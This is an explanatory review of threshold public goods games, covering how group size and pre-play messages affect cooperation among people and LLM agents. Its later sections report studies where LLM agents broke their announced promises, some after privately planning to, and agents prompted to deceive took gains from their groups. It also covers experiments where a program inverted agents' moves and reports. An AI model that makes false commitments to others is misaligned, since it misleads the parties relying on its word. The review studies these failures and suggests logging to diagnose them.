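A single unexpected contribution can be enough for a group to succeed in the volunteer's dilemma, but not in games where most members must contribute. In experiments on the second kind of game, larger groups have done worse. Feltovich and Grossman (2013), in *The effect of group size and cheap talk*, had groups of two to seven people play a stag hunt once. People in larger groups were less likely to join, which was the risky option, and their groups were less likely to coordinate successfully. Feltovich and Grossman report that this matches earlier findings.

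Larger groups may also benefit less from pre-play suggestions. In *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?* (Feltovich and Grossman, 2015), groups of 2 to 15 people played a threshold game once. In one version, each member chose a suggestion about what everyone should do, and the experimenters sent one at random to the whole group. Suggestions increased cooperation and payoffs, but the improvement shrank sharply as groups got larger. The same happened when everyone's suggestion went to the whole group.

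One would expect this if each listener decides independently whether to follow a suggestion. Suppose a suggestion to contribute convinces each player 90% of the time and the group needs everyone to contribute. In a pair, a player who contributes has a 90% chance of success. In a group of 15, the chance that the other 14 all contribute is only 23%.

Larger groups do better in some public goods games. In the linear game, which has no threshold, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) found that groups of 40 and 100 people provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, note that researchers still disagree about whether cooperation is harder in larger groups, easier, or easiest at some size in between. Part of this disagreement probably comes from treating games with different thresholds,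 or none, as the same.

### Groups of up to 256 LLM agents

Willis and colleagues tested LLM strategies in far larger threshold games than anyone else appears to have used. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies. Willis and colleagues worded each instruction four ways so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The collective prompts asked for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and the selfish prompts asked for an individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish one.

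The prompt gave the rules and stated that players could not communicate. It also described the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms. Each description had to cover the first and last rounds. If the resulting program didn't run, the model rewrote it from the same description. Willis and colleagues kept programs that ran but contained strategic mistakes, because those mistakes were part of the behaviour they wanted to measure.

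Each program takes the number of players as an input, so the same strategy can play in a group of any size. Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from a single model's strategies, varying the mix of selfish and collective ones and drawing 200 random groups for each mix. Everyone received the 2 units if at least half of the group contributed, and a player who held back got 1.

Contributing costs half of the benefit, so a selfish player gains from it on average only if the chance that their contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is above one half. If everyone contributes with the same probability, that chance cannot exceed 0.44, even in a group of four. In a single round, the only symmetric equilibrium at any of the four sizes is therefore for nobody to contribute.

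Welfare was highest when about half of the strategies were collective. To achieve high welfare, Claude's groups needed about 40% collective strategies, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Below these levels, welfare fell for all three models as the share of selfish strategies rose, and it fell faster in larger groups.

Averaging probably explains most of this difference between small and large groups. Suppose each agent contributes independently with the same probability, and the group needs half of its members to contribute.

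| Group size | Success rate if each agent contributes with probability 0.4 | Success rate if the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 82% |
| 16 | 28% | 86% |
| 64 | 7% | 96% |
| 256 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

A group of four in which agents contribute slightly too rarely still succeeds about half the time by luck. In a group of 256, the luck averages out and the group almost always fails. If agents contribute slightly more often than necessary, a larger group is more likely to succeed. A small change in membership can therefore affect a large group's chance of success much more than a small group's.

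But the strategies didn't contribute at fixed rates. Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. Selfish strategies contributed 19% to 24% of the time, depending on the model, while collective ones contributed 70% of the time for Gemini, 79% for Claude and 91% for GPT. In actual play, Claude's groups did well with fewer collective strategies than GPT's. These rates alone would suggest the opposite, since GPT's groups would need 39% collective strategies to reach an average contribution rate of one half, and Claude's would need 52%. Evidently it also matters how strategies react to how many players contributed in the previous round, and many of the histories in this test would rarely occur in a real game.

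Using the same program at every group size makes the groups easy to compare. But a model that chose each move itself might become more selfish or more cautious if told it was one of 256 players, and this experiment can't detect that change unless the model wrote it into the program.

### Why collective groups contribute too much

Groups made up only of collective strategies did worse than mixed groups because too many of their members contributed. In a large group, welfare on Willis and colleagues' scale is about 0.75 if everyone contributes and 1 if exactly half do. Each contribution beyond half brings no benefit and lowers the group's total payoff by 1 unit, so an agent that cares only about the group should not contribute when enough others do.

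The agents have no way to agree on who should hold back. Suppose all 256 contributed in the last round. Each agent can see that only 128 contributions are needed, but if they all conclude that their own isn't, nobody contributes. The group also loses much less by overshooting the threshold than by falling short. It loses 1 unit if 129 agents contribute instead of 128, but 511 units if only 127 do, because all 256 agents miss out on 2 units each and only one more agent keeps its 1 unit.

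Agents could still do better by deciding at random whether to contribute than by always contributing. If every agent in a group of four contributes with the same probability, the best probability is about 0.77, which gives an average score of 0.80. In a group of 256, the best probability is only about 0.58, because the fraction of agents that contribute varies less in larger groups, and the average score is about 0.96. Agents that care about the group and randomise well should therefore find this game easier in large groups, even without communicating.

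Most of the collective strategies seem to have taken the simpler approach of contributing regardless of what others do. Willis and colleagues found that they were closer to unconditional contribution in this game than in the two others they tested. This protects the group against missing the threshold, but when everyone contributes, an agent that stops contributing gains 1 unit per round without endangering the threshold. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is one reason selfish strategies spread when users copy whichever strategy earns the most.

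### Guessing a number together

In a threshold game, a large group can fail because its members free-ride or because they can't coordinate. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied coordination alone, using a game in which all players share a goal. Each player submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players get either "directional" feedback (whether the total was too high or too low) or "numerical" feedback (exactly how far off it was). They can't talk or see each other's numbers, and the game ends after 15 rounds if they haven't hit the target.

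Maini and colleagues compared groups of older LLMs with groups of people from an earlier experiment, using the same group sizes and targets. They prompted the LLMs to reason step by step. The table gives the average number of rounds needed, with unsolved games counted as 15 rounds.

| Players | Numerical, 2–3 players | Numerical, 10–17 players | Directional, 2–3 players | Directional, 10–17 players |
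|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 14.1 |

Both people and LLMs needed more rounds in larger groups. With directional feedback, all four models were faster than people in groups of two or three, but three of them were slower in groups of 10 to 17. The comparison is harder for numerical feedback, because Gemini and Llama were already slow in small groups and couldn't score worse than 15. Also, only four sessions had large groups.

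The decline happened because too many players adjusted at once, not because of free-riding, which could not have benefited anyone. If a group of ten is 20 short, it hits the target when each player adds 2 but overshoots by 180 when each adds 20. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error each round, while LLM groups corrected about 139% and so overshot the target.

People in large groups also coordinated by leaving some of the adjusting to others. With numerical feedback, 4% of people in the smallest groups kept the same number for a whole game, compared with 19% in the largest. When some players keep the same number, fewer have to adjust to each other. None of the LLM agents kept the same number for a whole game. Maini and colleagues later trained a Qwen model with rewards for keeping its number, and it changed its number less often.

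A threshold game is more forgiving in one respect, because the group still succeeds if contributions exceed the threshold. But a group that needs half of its members to contribute could have the same trouble. If every agent responds to a large surplus in one round by contributing less, the group may fall short in the next.

### Why the results differ

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by contrast, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found no clear effect of group size across six games with 41 open models. They measured how far play was from the group's best outcome, on a scale where 1 is the selfish equilibrium. The estimated effect was −0.001, too small to distinguish from zero.

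Kumar and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of sizes. Each game had two groups of 3 to 10 agents, or 6 to 20 players in total. Their estimate also combines all six games, only one of which is a collective-risk game, so opposite effects in different games could cancel out.

Their threshold was also low. In the standard version, ten players each received 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and together had to contribute 100 of their 1,000 tokens. By contrast, in Willis and colleagues' game, half of the players had to give up their whole unit every round. A group whose agents contribute far more than it needs will succeed at almost any size. Size should matter most when the usual contribution is close to the threshold, as in the table with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

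Research on a different game supports the idea that small tendencies become decisive in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations in which randomly paired agents try to choose the same one of two words. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of up to tens of thousands of agents.

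Populations based on GPT-4o chose the same word from one pair 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and always with 1,000. The other word pairs and models also had a size beyond which every population that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Populations sometimes chose a word that individual agents had initially liked less. Those based on Llama 3.1 favoured such a word with one pair, but only once they had at least six members.

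The results of this game suggest that large groups of LLM agents may settle on one outcome more predictably than small groups. They don't show that large groups will fail to contribute, because the game has no threshold and nobody gains by free-riding. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. In a repeated threshold game, this tendency could therefore lock a large group into either contributing or not contributing.

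Flint and colleagues recommend testing a range of group sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively as size changes, according to City St George's summary of their work. For threshold games, such a test should also vary how the threshold grows with group size. If the group always needs three contributors, adding agents creates more chances for someone to contribute by accident or out of generosity, as in the human volunteering experiments. If it always needs 60% of its members, a developer could see four or five agents succeed about half the time and then find that 200 copies of them almost never do.

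## Communication before contributing

In the largest groups of LLM agents, members often contributed too much or too little because they had no way to agree on who should hold back. One possible remedy is to let them talk before contributing. Economists call messages that are free to send and not binding "cheap talk". Such messages can lead players to expect one equilibrium instead of another, and can settle which players contribute, even though anyone can promise to contribute and then keep the money.

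### How a message that binds nobody can help

In a stag hunt, players have reason to join if they expect the others to join. In the earlier version where all five players must join, a player should join only if they think each of the others is at least 84% likely to do so. Suppose everyone first announces that they will join. A player who believes the announcements should join too, so players who expect others to believe them have a reason to keep their word. They also gain nothing by lying, since a player who stays out earns the same whatever the others do.

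This doesn't guarantee that talk will work. If everyone ignores the messages, nobody has a reason to send an honest one, so ignoring them is also an equilibrium. In some stag hunts, a player who stays out earns more when the others join. Promises are less informative in these games because even a player who plans to stay out has a reason to promise to join.

A public good is harder, because a player who expects success is tempted to free-ride. In the basic five-player game, which needs three contributors, if everyone promises to contribute and each player thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of doing so, a player's own contribution decides the outcome only about 5% of the time. The player would earn 5.96 on average by contributing and 9.48 by holding back, and this gain from breaking a promise grows as players trust each other's promises more.

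Naming three contributors and agreeing that the other two will give nothing works better. If each named player contributes with probability 0.9, a named player's contribution is pivotal 81% of the time and gains that player 4.1 on average. An unnamed player's contribution would be pivotal only 24% of the time and lose that player 1.6 on average, so everyone does best by following the plan. For contributing to be worthwhile, a named player needs to believe only that each of the other two named players will contribute with a probability of at least 0.63. Without a plan, no amount of confidence in the others makes contributing worthwhile at these payoffs.

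The players still have to agree on who contributes, and everyone would prefer to be one of the two who give nothing. A player might announce early on, "I'm not contributing." If two players do this and the others believe them, the remaining three must all contribute for the group to reach the threshold. If all five try it, the group fails. When the game has many rounds, the players can avoid this conflict by taking turns. Over ten rounds, each of the ten possible trios can contribute once, so each player pays six times and earns 7.6 per round on average.

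The format of the messages affects how quickly players can settle on who contributes. If five players can each send only "yes" or "no" at the same moment, and each says "yes" half the time, exactly three will say "yes" in 31% of cases. Repeating the exchange until exactly three do would take about three attempts on average. In an open conversation, one player can name all three contributors in a single sentence.

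### What people do with messages

People do name contributors when they can talk. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, had small groups play a game in which they received money only if a set number of members gave up a fixed amount. Groups that could talk worked out exactly how many contributors they needed and who these would be. All of these groups succeeded, with almost no unneeded contributions. Of the groups that couldn't talk, 35% had too few contributors, fewer than a third had exactly the right number, and the rest had too many.

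Van de Kragt and colleagues think naming contributors works because each named player knows that their own contribution is critical and that the other named players are in the same position. Contributing is then reasonable for players who expect the others to be reasonable too, although it isn't a dominant strategy, since a named player who contributes loses money if another drops out. Subjects in groups that named contributors also felt less risk and less conflict about what they ought to do. Groups that talked could also exchange promises and get to know each other, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the naming.

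Van de Kragt and colleagues point out that unreasonable members are a bigger problem in larger groups. If each named player keeps to the plan 90% of the time, a plan with three contributors succeeds 73% of the time, but one with 30 succeeds only 4% of the time.

Simpler messages have been less useful. In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) studied groups of three that needed two contributors, where each player knew only their own endowment. Without messages, people behaved much as the equilibrium model predicted. When they could first send one of two messages, they relied heavily on the messages they received, but what they sent was less systematic.

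*How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2015) compared three message formats in a similar game: a choice between two messages, a choice from a larger set of numbers, and unrestricted text chat. Two of the three players again had to contribute, but this time each player had a private cost of contributing. Ideally, the two players with the lowest costs would contribute, but players have a reason to exaggerate their costs, which limits how much any kind of message can help. Only the chat improved outcomes significantly, and it brought them to this theoretical limit.

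Numerical messages didn't help significantly, even though they can describe a cost more precisely than a yes or no. Chat may have worked better because one player can propose a complete plan and the others can accept it or object. The same difference appears in linear public goods games, where chat rooms have raised contributions substantially but numerical messages have had no net effect.

Talk can also help a group give up on a bad project. In another laboratory game with private information, messages helped mainly because players could agree to contribute nothing when at least one of them was better off without the project. The LLM agents that each paid 20 units to avoid a 10% risk could have benefited from a similar agreement.

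### Pledges between rich and poor

When contributions can vary in size, a group also has to agree on how much each member gives. This is easy if everyone starts with the same amount, because an equal split is obviously fair. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested what happens when some players start with more than others in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011).

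In one experiment, 240 students played the 50% version of Milinski's collective-risk game, in which six players with €40 each need to raise €120. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 per round from each player. In the others, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three. When players in these groups began to make their own choices, the "poor" ones had €28 left and the "rich" ones still had €40. The fund held €36 in every group at that point.

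In half of the groups of each kind, players also announced how much they planned to give, after rounds 3 and 7. These pledges were not binding.

| Starting position | Pledges | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 5 of 10 |
| Equal | Yes | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | No | 2 of 10 |
| Unequal | Yes | 6 of 10 |

Overall, 13 of the 20 groups that could make pledges succeeded in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, compared with 7 of the 20 that could not. They write that communication increased success "dramatically", but with so few groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

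It makes sense that pledges would matter more when players are unequal. If everyone in an unequal group pays €2 in each of the last seven rounds, the rich finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody pays any more, the rich finish with €20 on average and the poor with €14, so the poor gain nothing on average from the equal split that looks natural in other groups. If the rich pay €3 per round and the poor pay €1, they finish with €19 and €21, and the poor have a good reason to take part. But the rich have to show early that they are willing to pay more.

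In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich caught up with what the poor had already paid, and rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game. In those that failed, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. In round 4, the first in which players could choose, rich players gave €3.17 in the groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in those that failed. This doesn't prove that the rich players' generosity caused the success, since any group in which three players give more is closer to its target. In a survey after the game, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

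People mostly kept their pledges. Unequal groups pledged €32.60 on average for the last three rounds and gave €31.80, while equal groups pledged €29.60 and gave €30. Players whose contributions fell further below their pledges were less likely to be in a successful group.

Pledges help less when players lack an incentive to contribute. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, nearly all players kept their pledges when they knew the exact threshold, but few did when the range of possible thresholds was widest. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, players in every group could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions before the first and sixth rounds, but most of the groups that never learned more about their uncertain threshold still contributed less than $120.

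Messages may also help a group recover when it falls behind. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), another experiment modelled on climate change, found that cooperative players coped better with a growing shortfall when players could share how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on determined free-riders.

### One-word messages between language models

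The most striking result for LLM agents comes from a stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Four agents each chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters earned nothing and the hare hunters earned 3 points each. Hunting the stag earns more on average than hunting the hare if each of the other three agents hunts the stag with a probability of at least 0.67. The game lasted three rounds, and in one version each agent could first broadcast a single word to the group.

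Some groups consisted of four different models, all now old: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Others consisted of two pairs, each from one model family. The table shows how often agents hunted the stag.

| Group | Without messages | With one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

One version of the paper gives the figures with messages as 48.3% and 50.0%, but the higher ones are probably correct. The pairs earned exactly 30 points per agent over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone hunted the stag in every round. The lower figures are half the higher ones, perhaps because the calculation counted both of each agent's actions per round, sending a word and hunting.

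In rounds where the agents cooperated, 73% of the messages were the word "stag". Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", but Madmoun and Lahlou found these less effective, since they don't make clear which of the two actions the sender will choose. One word was enough because everyone had to do the same thing, so the agents had no roles to assign and only had to change what they expected of each other.

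Similar agents may have less need to communicate. Related pairs hunted the stag about half the time without messages. In Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, which required everyone to join, ten copies of one model coordinated well without messages. The payoffs and prompts were different, so the comparison is only rough.

The instructions could also explain part of the improvement. In the message stage, agents read that their goal was to "send a message that will help you coordinate with others". The prompt for the hunt then included a question about whether the words signalled an intent to cooperate. Agents in the silent version read neither. A good control would be to have agents write a word, then show the others a random word instead. Madmoun and Lahlou also don't report how many times they ran the stag hunt, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

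*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models in four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every choice. The four models came from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both agents also chose the cooperative action more often, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

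Messages reduced switching by 38.7 percentage points in the stag hunt and by 43.5 points in Harmony, a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Agents trying to maximise their payoff would not need messages in Harmony. Many of the agents seem to have had a simpler problem than coordination. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents switched after every round, often in step with their partners, so both cooperated in one round and neither did in the next. Messages apparently stopped this pattern. So small models that play better with messages have not necessarily used them to coordinate.

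### When agents can free-ride

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a linear public goods game with punishment. Each of four agents received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to contribute. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the agents shared it equally. After seeing each other's contributions, they could spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the agents' tokens, but lowered their average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5.

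Both with and without messages, agents finished with fewer than the 200 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. With contributions multiplied by 1.6, each agent would have had about 258 tokens in the silent groups and 285 in the talking ones if nobody had punished. Punishment must therefore have cost about 73 tokens per agent without messages and 158 with them. Perhaps agents who could talk punished more because they had promises to enforce.

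Another version multiplied contributions by 4 and used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. With messages, cooperation rose from 0% to 100% and the average payoff rose from 192.1 to 480. With four players, each token contributed returns one token to the contributor, so free-riding gains nothing. As in the stag hunt, the agents only had to expect each other to cooperate. The payoff of 480 is puzzling because ten rounds of full contributions would be worth 800 tokens to each agent before any punishment.

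Neither version has a threshold. The closest LLM experiment with one is probably *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026). In each of 30 rounds, four copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so at least two agents had to clean to stop it from growing. Cleaners earned nothing that round, while the harvesters divided the apples. Too much waste reduced the harvest, but only gradually, so one round with too few cleaners did little damage. In the version with messages, each agent sent the group one sentence after choosing, and the others read it before the next round. The program also reversed 10% of choices at random, so that agents couldn't be sure whether a selfish move was deliberate.

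Groups that mixed neutral agents with agents instructed to be benevolent earned less when they could communicate. The total payoff per round fell from 9.38 to 8.38 with one benevolent agent and three neutral ones, and from 9.19 to 8.67 with three benevolent agents and one neutral one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to too much cleaning, which left apples unharvested. One harvester can collect all the apples, so apples go unharvested only when all four agents clean. The agents had apparently encouraged each other to cooperate without settling who should do what. Groups that included an agent instructed to deceive earned more in total when they could communicate, but the deceiver took the gain.

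Agents in the simulated *Port of Mars* also talked, and their settlements survived more often with planning meetings than without them. But no experiment appears to have compared silent and talking LLM agents in a threshold public goods game proper. A first experiment could use the five-player game, with separate versions for silence, yes-or-no messages and open chat. Researchers would need to measure welfare as well as success, because agents that keep their word can reach the threshold every time and still contribute more than necessary. If all five promise to contribute, they make two more contributions than if they name three contributors.

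Success also benefits only the members of the group. Suppose five companies sell the same product, and its price rises if at least three of them cut their output. All five then earn more, including any that cut nothing. The higher price is a threshold public good for the companies, but their customers pay more. Discussing which three will cut output helps the companies just as discussion helped van de Kragt's students. Competition law in many countries prohibits agreements to cut output, even though the companies could not enforce them in court.

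## Broken promises and false reports

When a group that can talk still misses its threshold, an agent may have promised to contribute and then kept its money. Or the agent may have done what it promised, but a software fault or an attacker changed its move, or the report of that move, before it reached the rest of the group.

An agent's announcement, its choice, the report the others read about that choice, and the action the game executes can all differ. The table shows an agent that has said it will join a stag hunt.

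| Case | Announced | Chosen | Reported to the others | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | Join | Join | Join | Join |
| Broken promise | Join | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| False report | Join | Join | Stay out | Join |
| Inverted action | Join | Join | Stay out | Stay out |

The other agents see only the announcement and the report, so the agent looks like a liar to them in each of the last three cases.

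### Promises that the agent didn't write

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models of the GPT-5 generation in six games. They tested one agent at a time and assigned all the announcements, including the agent's own, so that every model would face the same situations. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, they might tell the agent in its prompt that it had publicly announced it would volunteer, and that two of the four others had announced the same. The agent then chose its real action in private. Each model answered five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its choice. They counted a choice as a lie if it differed from the agent's announcement.

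By this measure the models lied 56.6% of the time. Much of this probably reflects indifference to promises that were assigned to them, since agents were instructed to maximise their payout and not told to keep their word. In the linear public goods game, an agent could contribute zero to five tokens. One that always contributed nothing would lie whenever its assigned announcement was above zero, which is five times in six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B lied at exactly that rate. About half of the agents' explanations for their lies didn't mention the announcement, although the prompt had asked only for brief reasoning.

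Shi and colleagues sorted the lies by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. A "win-win" lie benefits the liar without harming the group, and a "selfish" one benefits the liar at the group's expense. An "altruistic" lie helps only the group, and a "sabotaging" one helps neither. When a win-win lie was possible, the models told one 73% of the time, compared with 38% for selfish lies. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the games rather than restraint, because the two kinds of lie mostly come from different games.

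In this volunteer's dilemma, an agent that volunteers earns 0, an agent that holds back earns 1 if another volunteers, and every agent earns −5 if none volunteers. Agents can tell only two kinds of lie.

| Announcement | Others who promise to volunteer | Effect of doing the opposite | Type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | At least one | The agent gains 1 and the others lose nothing | Win-win |
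| Volunteer | None | The agent loses 5 and each of the others loses 6 | Sabotaging |
| Hold back | None | The agent gains 5 and each of the others gains 6 | Win-win |
| Hold back | At least one | The agent loses 1 and the others lose nothing | Sabotaging |

An agent that always made the best reply to the announcements would lie in exactly half of the situations, whatever the group size. GPT-5-mini did so at every size. The nine models lied in an average of 35% to 41% of situations in groups of three to ten, with no trend as groups grew.

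A lower lying rate isn't necessarily better. Qwen3-235B never lied in groups of three or four, so it held back as announced even when nobody else had promised to volunteer. Everyone in such a group would have lost 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B each told one sabotaging lie in groups of three, four and five. The published rates don't show whether they broke the only promise to volunteer, which is a disaster, or volunteered unnecessarily, which is a small waste.

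### Why a pivotal promise matters more

In a group of five, breaking the only promise to volunteer lowers the members' combined payoff by 29. If two members promise and one breaks the promise, the combined payoff does not fall as long as the other still volunteers.

The difference is larger still in the five-player game that needs three contributors (benefit 10, cost 4). If exactly three players promise to contribute and one of them keeps the money, the group loses the whole benefit of 50 and wastes the other two contributions, so its total payoff falls from 38 to −8. If four players promise and one keeps the money, the total rises from 34 to 38. In the linear game, by contrast, a broken promise reduces the others' payoffs by the same amount no matter how many of them keep their promises.

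So an overall lying rate is a poor measure of harm in a threshold game, as it is in other games. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5-mini agents fought over resources and declared whom they would attack next. Even without permission to lie, the agents made false declarations 44% of the time. But most of these were empty threats or attacks on a different target, and agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

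### When every agent breaks its promise at once

Breaking an unneeded promise is harmless only if the others keep theirs, and copies of one model may all reason the same way. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five copies played the same volunteer's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, read the earlier announcements before making its own public one, and then chose its action after reading all the announcements.

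In the first round, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 and groups of Llama-4-Maverick earned an average of exactly −5, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in any of the 20 games that each model played. The 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents that broke their announcements must therefore have promised to volunteer. In the typical Claude group, three agents promised to volunteer and none did. Judged individually, most of these lies would count as win-win.

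The table covers all ten rounds. The last column is a range calculated from the average payoffs, which depend on whether any agents volunteered and how many did.

| Model | Announcements broken | Broken announcements that the private plan foresaw | Average payoff | Rounds with no volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 4% | −0.73 | 15–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 44% | −1.39 | 28–38% |
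| Llama-4-Maverick | 66% | 87% | −0.38 | 10–20% |

Llama's agents broke the most promises but earned the most, because an agent usually volunteered in the rounds after the disastrous first one. GPT-5.2's agents rarely planned to break their word. They mostly announced their real plans, then changed their minds after hearing the others, so their broken promises were as much a coordination problem as an honesty problem.

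Promise-breaking can also be much rarer. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a linear public goods game and could state how much they would contribute. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its explicit promises, and the other five models broke far fewer. Seyedin and colleagues didn't count small shortfalls as broken promises, so their rates aren't comparable with those above. When they added a manager who could punish and reward players, Qwen's agents, which had never contributed before, contributed in 56% to 76% of decisions but still made false promises.

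### Altering a move after the agent has chosen it

Liu and colleagues studied the other failure, in which the agent does nothing wrong. Seven models played their stag hunt, in which joining pays 4 or 0 and staying out always pays 2. All the agents in a group ran the same model, and each group played up to four rounds.

The agents choose in a fixed order. Each gives its action, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason, which all later agents can read. At the start of a game, a program randomly selects some of the agents without telling anyone how many or which ones. Whenever a selected agent answers, the program saves the original choice and replaces it with the opposite one. It also asks the same model to write a new reason that fits the replacement. The next agent sees only the altered entry, and the altered action determines everyone's payoffs.

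The program saves the agents' original choices, so Liu and colleagues could calculate success both from what the agents chose and from what the game executed. The results below are for games with five players that needed three to join.

| Agents with inverted actions | Success according to original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 (80%) | 78% | 12% |

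Most of the collapse in the last column is arithmetic and doesn't show that the agents stopped cooperating. If all five agents choose to join, inverting one of them leaves four joiners and inverting two leaves three, which is still enough. Inverting three leaves only two, so the project fails. With four inverted, the project would also fail every time, even if all five agents chose to join.

The 12% of rounds that succeeded required some agents to choose not to join. With four agents inverted, the game can execute three joins only if at least two of the four originally chose not to join. A group in this condition can therefore do better by being less cooperative, and actual success does not indicate what the agents were trying to do.

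The fall in the middle column, from 97% to 78%, is the part that could reflect lost confidence. It is 19 percentage points, while actual success fell by 85. Any loss of confidence was too small to protect the agents. Agents whose actions were left alone earned an average of 1.44 per round when four of the five actions were inverted, and 1.70 when three were. They would have earned 2 by always staying out. If the game had executed everyone's original choices, they would have earned 3.03 and 3.22. Joining earns at most 2 more than staying out, so they must have chosen to join at least 52% and 61% of the time, respectively.

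The agents may have kept joining because of the prompt, which told them that their goal was to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trusted others' reports. Agents told to look after their own payoff might have given up sooner.

The type of alteration matters too. For three of the models, Liu and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the selected agents' actions with random ones. Averaged over a range of settings, success in the first round was 82% with random replacement and 61% with inversion. By the third round there was no difference. The early gap is again to be expected arithmetically, since a random replacement leaves the original action in place half the time. If all five agents choose to join and four of them get random actions, the group has a 69% chance of success.

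### Did the agents react to the false reports?

Several results suggest that they did. Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to join if all the earlier reports showed joining than if none did. When the program inverted the reported choices of one or two of the five agents, the hidden original choices predicted the remaining agents' behaviour better than the visible reports did, but the visible reports were the better predictor when it inverted three or four.

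This evidence is correlational. Copies of one model tend to choose alike, so an agent's choice could match the earlier reports without depending on them. That explanation is weaker when most actions are inverted, because a shared tendency to join would then produce mostly reports of staying out, and the agents' choices would contradict those reports. The results for three and four inverted agents are therefore the most convincing.

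The size of the reaction is harder to determine. Liu and colleagues ran no games without inversion for groups of three or five, so the 97% comes from groups in which one agent was already inverted. The original choices in later rounds may also reflect earlier false reports, so the 78% may not be what the group would have achieved with an accurate record. The program also always changed the report and the executed action together, so an agent that stopped joining could have been responding to the reports or to the project's repeated failure.

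### What a designer needs to log

A developer who keeps only the public record can't tell a broken promise from an inverted action. The log has to include each announcement, the choice exactly as the model returned it, the report each of the other agents received, and the action the game executed. If the announcement and the choice differ, the agent broke its promise. If the choice differs from the report or the executed action, the fault lies in the software around the agent. These cases need different remedies, because punishing an agent for an altered move would punish one that was cooperating.

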